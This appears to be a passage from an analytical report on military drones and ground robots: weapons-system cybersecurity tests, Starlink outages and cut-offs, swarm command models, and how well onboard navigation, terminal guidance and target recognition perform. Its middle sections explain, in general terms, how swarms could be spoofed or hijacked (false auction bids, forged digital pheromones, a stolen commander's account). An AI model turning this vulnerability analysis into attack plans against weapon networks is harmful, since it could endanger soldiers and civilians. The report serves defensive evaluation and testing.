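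Accounts of the response conflict. The Air Force said its cyber-defence unit, the 24th Air Force, detected the malware on 15 September and then told the base, Creech. Shachtman (2011) wrote in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* that officials at Creech knew about the infection for two weeks without telling the 24th, which learned of it from the blog Danger Room. He also said the malware recorded pilots' keystrokes, whereas the Air Force called it a credential stealer, a program that collects usernames and passwords.

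Nothing public suggests that the malware affected a flight or that anyone used it to command a drone. The Creech infection is good evidence that malware can get into a drone control station, but not that an enemy can then fly the drones. A stolen password would matter more in a network where one account can direct a whole fleet.

### What Pentagon testers could do

The best public evidence of what an intruder could do comes from Pentagon testers, who attack American weapons to find their flaws. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed their 2012–2017 results in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It found that the testers routinely discovered flaws serious enough to threaten the mission in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined.

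One team of two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators were seeing and could manipulate the system. A third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The teams mostly needed only simple tools. Several systems still had the default passwords of commercial software, which anyone could look up on the internet.

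Operators often failed to notice the test attacks. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it. When another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. In a third test, the warning software identified the intrusion, but people had stopped paying attention to it because it always showed red. An operator of many robots would face the same difficulty, since a robot that stops responding may have been hacked or jammed, or may just be stuck in a ditch.

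GAO did not name the weapons, and their makers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. But in one case, the testers found that only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been corrected. The results may understate the problem, because the Pentagon had not tested every weapon and the tests did not cover the full range of threats. One system kept out remote attackers but was still open to people with physical access.

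The Pentagon has improved unevenly since then. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found more testing during development, but it also found that three of the five contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. This matters because a contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. In May 2026 the Navy said it expected to finish guidance on such requirements for itself and the Marine Corps by the end of the 2028 financial year.

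GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed key cybersecurity assessments before the milestones they were meant to inform. Among programmes meant to deliver quickly, only four of 19 had completed or planned their assessments on time, compared with three of 12 the year before. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside it.

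The rapid programmes most often miss the recommended assessment dates, and they are the closest comparison for drones that the Pentagon wants to field quickly. However, a late assessment doesn't prove that a weapon is insecure, and GAO looked at the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, not at cheap attack drones.

### The Army's prototype command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that combines information from soldiers, sensors and vehicles for commanders. The defence company Anduril leads its development, with partners including the software company Palantir. On 5 September 2025 an Army technology official wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

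The memo said that any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. Someone who stole a junior soldier's password might therefore see as much as someone who stole a general's. The platform also kept no log of users' actions. If a network that controls weapons also lacked a log, investigators might not be able to tell whether a commander, a careless soldier or an intruder had ordered a strike.

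The platform also hosted outside applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found flaws in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer said the memo was part of the process for finding and fixing problems.

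That defence is reasonable for a prototype, and by August 2026 the Army had evidence of progress. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a platform with more than 40 applications, some for drone operations. Officials said every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews before soldiers use it. During testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated the application while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

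Automatic isolation limits the damage from an intruder, but it can also cause an outage. If the suspect application were directing 100 drones, isolating it would leave them without orders, so an enemy might try to trigger a false alarm. At the same exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups. The Army tentatively plans to equip all its units by the 2032 financial year, though GAO found that it had no detailed schedule or cost.

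### Starlink failures and cut-offs

The clearest cases of robots losing a central network involved no attacker. SpaceX's Starlink network stopped working worldwide for about two and a half hours on the night of 24 July 2025. Protz (2025) reports in *Starlink back online overnight* that a Starlink vice president blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Ukrainian units flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, their drone commander said in Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025).

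Another global Starlink outage that August left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour. Navy documents reviewed by Jeans (2026) in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* also describe tests in April 2025 in which Starlink struggled to carry the data for several boats and aircraft at once. In its report on those tests, the Navy also blamed radios and a network system from two other companies, so a different satellite provider might not have solved the problem.

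An enemy would have to disable a great many of Starlink's almost 10,000 satellites to break the network, but the July outage shows that a failure in shared software can stop them all. A boat can drift for an hour and carry on, but a small drone with 20 minutes of battery left can't, so the same outage could destroy an airborne fleet. Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Jeans that Starlink's low cost and wide coverage still justify the risk.

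A provider can also cut off a fleet deliberately. Russian troops had been using Starlink terminals that intermediaries imported through third countries and registered to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. By the end of 2025 they were fitting them to drones that could strike up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. Ukraine and SpaceX responded with a list of approved terminals. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, although the Institute for the Study of War dates the start of the block to 1 February.

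SpaceX's Starlink block disrupted Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit. A Ukrainian drone commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a substitute, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit*.

Eight months later the same dependence hurt Ukraine. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian officials said SpaceX had limited some Starlink services, causing dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and forcing units to cancel missions, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). One Ukrainian corps told NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) that drones were losing the signal at 110 kilometres an hour. At that speed a drone covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds and 600 metres in 20, which is much too far for a hand-flown aircraft to travel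 without a pilot. A limit based on speed would affect drones but not terminals in dugouts.

NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* cites a commander whose drones lost their video feed on the way to Russian targets. The drones used Starshield, a satellite internet service that the Pentagon pays for.

The reason for the October limits was unclear at first, though Washington had been pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reported two days later that the White House had asked for the limits and that SpaceX had given no warning. If so, an ally's government interrupted the missions through a private company.

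Attacks, failures and decisions by a provider need different remedies.

| Event | Cause | Would better cybersecurity have helped? | Would a second provider have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware at Creech, 2011 | Malicious software | Yes | No |
| Overload in Navy tests, April 2025 | Too much data for the equipment | No | Perhaps, if it had spare capacity |
| Starlink outages, July and August 2025 | Technical failure; in July, SpaceX's software | Not against an ordinary fault | Yes, if it didn't depend on Starlink |
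| Block on Russian terminals, February 2026 | Decision by SpaceX and Ukraine | No | Yes, if it was willing to serve Russia |
| Limits in Ukraine, October 2026 | Decision by SpaceX, reportedly at the White House's request | No | Yes, if the White House couldn't influence it |

The documented harm to robots in these cases came from outages and cut-offs. None of the cases involved an enemy taking over a central server and sending false orders to a fleet, though the Pentagon's tests make such an attack plausible. An army that spends heavily on keeping out hackers but relies on one satellite company has probably neglected the more likely problem of losing its connection.

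### AI-assisted intrusions

AI could help intruders exploit a weapon's known flaws before anyone fixes them. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months because the system was so complex. If AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw from weeks to days, they could use the flaw during most of the months spent testing the fix. There is still no public evidence of an AI-assisted break-in to a network that controls military robots.

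Defenders can use AI too, and may have to when links fail. Most organisations send warnings from their computers to a central team, which investigates and removes malware remotely. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, point out that this can't work if the enemy has jammed the robot's connection to that team. They propose software on each machine that hunts for malware by itself, though they acknowledge that it might delete something important and break the machine. A robot defended this way would need some autonomy even if a person made every decision about targets.

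### Four ways to command a swarm

An army can also depend less on a central server by letting its robots coordinate among themselves. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways to command a swarm. A swarm might be 100 drones searching a town for a missile launcher.

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which gives each drone a street to search. Under hierarchical control, the planner gives each of ten group leaders a district, and the leaders divide the streets among their own drones. With coordination by consensus, the drones vote or hold auctions. In an auction, nearby drones announce how long they would need to reach a street, and the quickest takes the job. With emergent coordination, each drone follows simple rules, such as keeping its distance from the others and avoiding places already searched. The search pattern results from these rules without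 anyone assigning streets, much as a flock of birds forms without a leader.

Central control needs the most bandwidth. If 100 drones each send a 200-bit report every second, the planner receives 20,000 bits per second, not counting pictures. If ten leaders each send one 200-bit summary per second instead, the planner receives 2,000 bits per second. Consensus works with weaker links because most messages can stay between neighbours. Emergent coordination may need no radio messages, since drones can react to what they see each other doing. Scharre notes that jamming can't interrupt communication that doesn't use a link.

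A central planner with a view of the whole town may quickly find a good way to divide the streets among drones, while drones that bargain with each other or follow local rules may need many rounds to find one as good. But a drone that suddenly meets a roadblock or a gun can react sooner if it doesn't have to consult the planner.

| Model | Bandwidth | Speed | Predictability | What one break-in yields |
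|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | High | Good plans quickly, but slower reactions on the spot | High | The whole fleet, if the intruder reaches the planner |
| Hierarchical | Moderate | Quick within a group, slower when the overall plan changes | Fairly high | One group through its leader, or the whole fleet through the top planner |
| Consensus | Low, mostly between neighbours | Several rounds of messages for each decision | Moderate | One robot, plus its votes or bids |
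| Emergent | Very low or none | Immediate reactions, but a good overall pattern may take time | Low | One robot, plus whatever its neighbours do in response |

Emergent coordination is hard to predict, which is a serious drawback for weapons. Scharre compares decentralised swarms with the Allied paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy on D-Day and confused the Germans by fighting in small groups. He suggests that soldiers in that position can follow guidance as simple as "shoot anyone not dressed like you". A paratrooper would understand that this didn't include civilians such as farmers, but a drone that applied the rule literally would attack them.

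### Whether anyone can hijack a leaderless swarm

A swarm with no central controller "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", Scharre argues, although an enemy could take over some of its members. He offers this as a matter of logic and cites no test. If the enemy has to capture the drones one at a time, the arithmetic supports him. Suppose five drones decide by majority vote, and the enemy has an independent 10 percent chance of taking over each one. The chance of controlling at least three is

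10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or about 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single planner that is equally hard to break into. The advantage disappears if the drones share a flaw that lets the enemy into all five.

Auctions are easier to disrupt than votes. An enemy who captured only one drone could make it claim to be closest to every street, win every job and search nothing, while the other drones carried on as if the town were covered. Designers can limit the damage by having the drones check one another's work and reassign any job that nobody finishes.

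*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that when members of a group exchange unsigned messages, the honest ones can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of the group are faulty or lying. A swarm of 100 drones could therefore tolerate up to 33 faulty or lying ones. Signed messages raise that limit, but a captured drone could still send false reports.

An enemy may also be able to steer a swarm without capturing any of its drones. Scharre suggests that operators could guide drones with simulated pheromones, digital marks that attract them to targets and repel them from threats. An enemy who forged these marks could draw the whole swarm to the wrong place. Drones that follow their neighbours by sight could be similarly vulnerable to decoys.

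A swarm without a central controller usually still has a commander who sets its goals, which is the strongest reason to doubt the claim. An intruder who takes over the commander's account could send all 100 drones to another town with one order, and the drones would cooperate efficiently to carry it out. Altered software could do the same if it reached every drone before launch. Scharre is right that decentralisation removes the planner as a target, but the commander's account and the update system can still be attacked.

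Testers could compare the four models by giving a hostile team control of one drone, then a group leader and finally the commander's account, and counting how many drones follow false orders each time. The Pentagon could add this test to trials like Swarm Forge, which already asked for swarms that survive the loss of any one machine, an easier task than coping with one that sends false information.

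An army could also make a stolen commander's account less useful by requiring two people with separate accounts to approve a strike or a new target area. If an enemy has a 1 percent chance of stealing each account, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both is one in 10,000. A recall could need only one person, since a false recall usually wastes a mission while a false strike order can kill people. But an enemy who stole one account could send every drone home during an attack, so an army that expected this might require two people to recall the whole fleet and only one to recall a few drones.

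## How well robots perform without an operator

A robot working without a server or a radio link has to do what the server and the operator used to do. A small onboard computer can now do some of this well, but not all of it.

After dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, Kateryna Bondar concluded in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that full autonomy did not yet exist on the battlefield, mainly because the AI was not good enough. Software had taken over single functions, such as flying the last stretch to a target, but people still decided what to attack. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, and it built about 2 million drones in all that year.

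These features have spread quickly since then. According to *Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Ukrainian units now strike targets with more than 70 systems that use AI or computer vision, and the ministry wants such features on every frontline drone. This wide use shows how much soldiers want the features, but it doesn't measure how well each function works.

### Navigation without satellite signals

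A drone that loses satellite signals can estimate its position from its motion sensors and from how far the ground shifts between camera frames, but small errors accumulate. If the error is 2 percent of the distance flown, it reaches 200 metres after 10 kilometres and 2 kilometres after 100 kilometres.

A drone can remove the accumulated error by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, as Russia's Susanin system does. The software scales and rotates the camera picture, slides it over the stored image of the area where the drone could be, and picks the place where roads, rivers and field edges line up best. With the same 2 percent drift and a good match every 5 kilometres, the drone is never much more than 100 metres off.

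This is affordable because the task is narrow. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists navigation without satellites among the predictable tasks that don't need much processing power or memory, or a connection to a data centre. The map is small too. A strip 200 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide, at one pixel per metre, contains

200,000 × 2,000 = 400 million pixels,

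or about 400 megabytes in black and white, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Drones made by the American company Skydio could at first navigate by camera only below 30 metres, because from higher up the camera picked up too few distinct features. The company told CSIS that better software and more flight data had raised the limit to 300 metres.

Shield AI's software estimates an aircraft's position by calculating the path that best fits all the readings from its cameras, motion sensors and satellite receiver. In 2024 the company's V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off vertically, passed a test in Ukraine against seven jammers operating at once. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found an air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces hit with rockets. This account comes from Shield AI, but Ukrainian forces took part in the mission.

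Ukraine's long-range drones have hit refineries and airfields far inside Russia, even though they have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, often on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. But in early 2025 the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of the successful refinery attacks, still had a crew flying most of the final approach by hand. A drone that can find a refinery to within 100 metres is not nearly accurate enough to hit a particular tank there.

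### Terminal guidance after the link drops

Once the pilot has marked a target, the software stores its appearance and looks for the same pattern near its last position in the next frame. It measures how far the target has moved from the centre of the picture and steers the drone to bring the target back to the centre. It repeats this many times a second until impact.

Following a target is much easier than finding one. A 1,280-by-720 image has about 920,000 pixels, but the tracker may only need to search a 100-by-100 patch, about 1 percent of the image. This is one reason a cheap chip is enough. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps adjusting the target's outline as the view changes.

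The software also reacts faster than a distant pilot. Operators told CSIS that their signals were delayed by two to three seconds. In that time, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres. If a tracker processes 30 frames a second, the truck moves less than half a metre between frames.

Bondar's interviews are also the best-known source for hit rates. Operators put the success rate of most missions with small, cheap FPV drones at 10–15 percent, and that of highly skilled pilots at 30–50 percent. According to the summary, autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

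CSIS says this makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed", but the figures work out to between 3.5 and 8 times. For a highly skilled pilot, the gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

Even so, the savings could be large. At a 12 percent hit rate an army needs about eight drones per hit, and at 75 percent it needs one or two. If a drone costs $500 and the module $100, the cost per hit falls from

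$500 ÷ 0.12 ≈ $4,200 to $600 ÷ 0.75 = $800.

Terminal guidance can produce such a gain only if most drones already get close enough to lock on. If 15 of 100 drones hit without the software and 75 hit with it, at least 75 must have reached the point where the pilot could mark the target. Without the software, at least 60 of those would have failed after that point. That is plausible if the target carries a jammer with a range of 200 to 300 metres, but much less plausible if a powerful jammer cuts the link while the drone is still kilometres away.

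Some systems also help drones cross jammed areas. VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. The pilot switches it on when the signal fades, and the drone flies straight until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot can search for a target again.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a 2026 test in which seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly 2 kilometres and lock on from at least 500 metres away, and then the pilot had to let go of the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers achieved the two hits needed to pass, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

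Two hits in three attempts is an easy standard to meet. A drone that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing, and one that hits 70 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance. The group result is stronger evidence than any single pass, because if all seven products hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about 6 percent of such tests. The ministry mentions no jamming, decoys or other traffic, so the results probably show how the modules perform in fairly easy conditions.

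| Guidance | Reported success | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone flown by hand | 10–15% | Operators interviewed by CSIS, most missions |
| The same, with a highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| FPV drone with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | CSIS interviews; a hit anywhere within a "reasonable radius" |
| Terminal guidance modules from seven makers | Six makers had at least two hits in three attempts | Official test in 2026 against one moving vehicle |
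| Fibre-optic drone flown by hand | As low as 20% | Trade press, Army Technology; other estimates are far higher |

The other figures for 2026 measure how much AI guidance is used. The ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance have grown tenfold since the beginning of the year, but this could happen without any change in the hit rate if crews flew ten times as many of these drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for drones that hunt supply convoys.

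One of the latter is the American-made Hornet, which has a range of more than 200 kilometres. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a defence source says that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that analysts identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. These two numbers can't be used to calculate a hit rate, because they cover different months and targets, and analysts can count only the strikes they can see.

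RSIS also calls the guidance "immune" to jamming, which is true only once it has taken over from the operator. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) cites the defence ministry as saying that operators first fly these drones to the target area, and onboard software then handles the search and the final approach.

### Recognising a target

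To train recognition software, developers show a neural network many pictures in which people have drawn boxes around tanks, trucks and soldiers and labeled them. The network adjusts itself until its boxes and labels match theirs. On a new, unmarked picture, it gives each box it draws a score, and the developers choose how high the score must be before the software reports a target. With a lower threshold, the software finds more real targets but also raises more false alarms.

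Three developments made this cheap enough for an expendable drone. Developers could start from free computer vision software instead of writing their own. They found that several small models, each for one kind of camera or footage, were more accurate than one large model, and small models run on small chips. The war also produced images for training the models. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the country's Avengers Labs, where companies train models on military data, has 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield.

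CSIS found that typical recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 1 kilometre, the software has little detail to work with. For example, a camera with a 60-degree view would capture a scene about 1,155 metres wide, so an image 1,280 pixels wide would have only about 1.1 pixels per metre.

| Object | At 1 km | At 300 m | At 100 m |
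|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, 7 m long | 8 pixels | 26 pixels | 78 pixels |
| Rifle, 1 m long | 1 pixel | 4 pixels | 11 pixels |

A zoom lens captures a distant object in more pixels but narrows the view. Eight pixels may be enough to suggest a vehicle, but software cannot identify a rifle from one pixel. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that waits until it is 100 metres from a target has less than four seconds to decide.

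Few results have been published. The ministry says its software detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment that appears in video streamed to Vezha, part of the Delta battle-management system, and takes 2.2 seconds per item. That detection rate may be good enough to help an analyst who is also watching. The software runs on the streamed video, not on board the drone. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, which matters more when a weapon acts on the result.

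### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong targets

Suppose that a drone watches a road on which 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones pass. Its software wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian vehicles and finds 90 percent of the military ones. It produces

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false targets and 10 × 0.90 = 9 real ones.

More than half of the vehicles the software flags are civilian, although its maker could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate on civilian traffic. The same software does very well where there are hardly any civilians.

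| Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles | False targets | Real targets | Share of flagged vehicles that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 8% |

An army that has tested its drones near the front, where most civilians have fled, can't assume they will perform as well on a highway 100 kilometres behind it, where the new medium-range drones fly. This is the strongest technical argument for limiting where such weapons may search for targets.

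For 95 percent of the flagged vehicles in the third row to be military, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 2,100. Raising the threshold would reduce false flags, but the software would miss more military vehicles. Looking twice would cut the false targets from 10 to 0.1 if the two looks were independent. The actual reduction would be smaller, because a delivery van that resembles an army truck in one frame usually resembles it in the next.

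Buyers also need to know what an error rate is a percentage of. CSIS reports a 1.6 percent false positive rate for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. That is excellent if it means 1.6 percent of alarms are false, but if Zvook reacts to 1.6 percent of all harmless sounds, such as cars and birds, it would raise false alarms constantly.

### What still confuses the software

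Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns. Ukraine's ministry says its software can tell many of them from real equipment by their shape, surface and heat, but it has published no figures. Nets and branches hide the outlines that a neural network has learned. Russian crews have also painted vehicles with zebra stripes to mislead recognition software.

Ordinary cameras work less well in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Thermal cameras work at night, but they also perform worse in fog and rain. Recognizing a target is difficult in towns because walls hide part of it and many more objects can be mistaken for it.

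Unfamiliar scenes are harder to prepare for. In 2022 the Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, which showed Russian columns driving through northern Ukraine. Those models became much less useful when the Russians retreated from the north. The new footage came from drones and showed vehicles from above, at many sizes and resolutions, so the team had to rebuild its data and methods. Developers now retrain their models constantly as the enemy changes its camouflage. An army fighting in a new region will at first have to use models trained on data from other places.

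Telling fighters from civilians is a different kind of problem, because an image often doesn't show which a person is. The maker of ZIR, another Ukrainian targeting module, says it can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. But soldiers also drive civilian cars, and a farmer may wear an old army jacket. A sharper image of the jacket wouldn't show whether its wearer is a soldier. An operator can also misjudge the image, but may know that the village was evacuated last week, or be able to wait.

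Robots can recognise targets most easily in the air, where hardly anything civilian looks and moves like a Shahed attack drone. A mistake there is also less likely to kill anyone. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) describes the P1-SUN Long, which was trained on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. It can detect a target up to 800 metres away and attacks after the operator confirms.

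Another interceptor shot down a Shahed in Kharkiv region with 95 percent of the engagement automated, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). That figure is the share of steps automated, not the interceptor's hit rate.

### Ground robots and the AI KIT

Driving across country is harder than flying over it because so many things on the ground can stop a robot. In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to apply autonomous navigation to ground robots. In February 2026, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues still described the robots as experimental in *Mapping the MilTech War*. They attributed this to poor communications and the difficulty of crossing the last stretch unseen.

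The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore has since added an autonomous module, the AI KIT, to its TerMIT robots. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) explains how it works. Away from roads, the software looks for a passable route or for tracks left by other vehicles. It assesses the size and nature of an obstacle without having to identify it, because a fallen tree and a wrecked car both block the way. At night and in bad weather, it uses a thermal camera. If the robot can't go on, it follows preset rules.

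Avoiding an obstacle is simpler than recognizing a target because the robot doesn't have to identify the obstacle. Some danger remains, because a mine or deep mud can look like open ground.

Soldiers from the Achilles brigade tested the module on a combat mission in late August. Tencore says the route took 17 hours and calls the mission the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground robots. The duration doesn't show how well the robots drove without the distance and the number of times a person had to step in. The testers of the American vehicles in the 2005 workshop report did record how much of the distance the software drove.

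Tencore's chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said a regimental commander's statistics showed that the company's AI module had helped save more than 30 percent of the robots, according to Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026). This is a manufacturer's summary of a customer's voice message, and it's unclear whether the figure means 30 percent of all the robots or 30 percent of those that would have been lost. If a unit sends out 20 robots and normally loses ten, it would lose only four in the first case and seven in the second. Either improvement would be valuable, but chance could produce the smaller one in a group of 20, and commanders may have sent the robots with the module on different routes.

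The company's accounts of what the robot can do without a link are also hard to reconcile. In November Vasylichenko said the robot could detect when it had lost both signal and position and continue its mission on programmed instructions. In December Tencore said it was still working on letting robots keep moving without an operator, communications or satellite navigation, and that most of the missions customers had asked for required this ability. Perhaps the present version can carry out a short, prepared routine, and the company is developing one that can find its own way.

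Tencore had delivered just over 20 kits by November and planned to deliver 210 more. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 31,000 missions that month, so the kits can have handled only a small share of them. AI therefore looks promising for supply robots but has not been proven good enough, although a navigation error by a robot carrying water usually does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

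### Dividing tasks within a group

The main calculation in task division is simple. Suppose drone A needs two minutes to reach target 1 and three to reach target 2, while drone B needs three minutes to reach target 1 and nine to reach target 2. If each target in turn goes to the nearest free drone, A takes target 1 and B takes target 2, for a total of 11 flying minutes. Swapping the targets cuts the total to six.

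Ten drones can be assigned to ten targets in about 3.6 million ways, but standard methods find the best assignment in roughly a thousand steps, which a cheap chip can do almost instantly. Keeping the information up to date is harder, because drones crash, targets move and messages fail to arrive. Better AI models therefore did little to make this function affordable. Cheap mesh radios, and software that can run on aircraft from different makers, helped more.

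Shield AI demonstrated such a group in Oklahoma in June 2026, using the Hivemind software that the Pentagon had chosen for its LUCAS drones. According to the trade publication Defence Blog, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, a V-BAT stayed high up and connected the ground station to fast Hornet strike drones. These Hornets are made by Destinus and are unrelated to the Hornets in Ukraine. The drones started with a general plan, and as new information came in, Hivemind changed their routes and reassigned targets among them without a person's help.

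These are the maker's claims, with no figures for how many tasks the drones completed or how the result compared with a fixed plan. The group also depended on the V-BAT as a relay. If it had crashed or an enemy had jammed it, the Hornets might have had to carry on with old instructions. The demonstration is good evidence that one program can coordinate aircraft it wasn't designed for, but weak evidence of how a group would perform after losing all its links.

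Ukrainian specialists found no equipment for operator control in the Russian V2U drones they examined, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The drones carry visual markings that help them coordinate as a group without radio. These markings are probably enough to keep the drones together, but they can't convey that a target has moved. Kostiuk and colleagues judged in February that small teams of people and machines were still more practical than autonomous swarms.

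### Drones that chose their own targets

A drone can pass a separate test of each function and still fail a mission that requires them in sequence. If navigation, recognition and terminal guidance each succeed 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, the mission succeeds about 73 percent of the time (0.9³).

In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone with software from the start-up Scaleout Systems flew over a snowy test range. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. The software ran on board and, according to 24 Kanal, needed no connection to a server.

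The test became widely known only in September, through Amir's (2026) article *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. According to its headline, the drone relied on a map drawn by people. People also set the limits and pressed the start button. According to InternetUA's summary of the article, a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but didn't intervene.

This shows that a small aircraft can carry out the whole sequence, but not how often it would succeed. A drone that succeeds only once in 20 attempts could still succeed in a single public test. The aircraft was also choosing among objects on a military range, so ranking the wrong one first would have harmed nobody.

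In July, an experimental Russian drone killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, and on the last stretch it chose a target by itself, according to Ukrainian officials and specialists cited by The Insider. They believed the developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded against a wall, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times. Katola (2026) writes in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and unencrypted recognition software in the wreckage.

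Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) claims more than the evidence supports. People chose the petrol station as the target, so the drone may have been only semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its software also seems to have failed at avoiding an obstacle, not at recognising a tank. Better AI can't correct a decision to attack the wrong kind of place. Even with perfect recognition, the drone would have reached a civilian petrol station full of fuel, and people might have died there instead.

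### Tests for each function

Navigation and terminal guidance have the most evidence behind them, but even for these, most published figures come from interviews, manufacturers and short trials. Armies could collect much better data at little cost.

| Function | What testers should do | What they should record |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation in the air | Fly new routes in every season, with no link or satellite signals | Position error on arrival and the share of drones that get lost |
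| Terminal guidance | Switch it on for a random half of flights, cut the link without warning and let targets pass behind trees or similar vehicles | Hits, misses and anything else the drone struck |
| Recognition | Mix military vehicles, decoys and ordinary traffic in places and weather that the training data didn't cover | Military vehicles missed and civilian ones flagged |
| Driving | Use unfamiliar ground with mud, wreckage and dummy mines | Kilometres per human intervention and per robot lost |
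| Dividing tasks | Remove drones and block messages during the mission | Tasks left undone or done twice, compared with a fixed plan |

Testing terminal guidance would be quick. If the software raises the hit rate from 30 to 60 percent, about 40 flights with it and 40 without would have a four-in-five chance of showing the difference. To show that its drones hit more than 70 percent of the time, a manufacturer would need about 26 hits in 30 attempts, rather than two hits in three.

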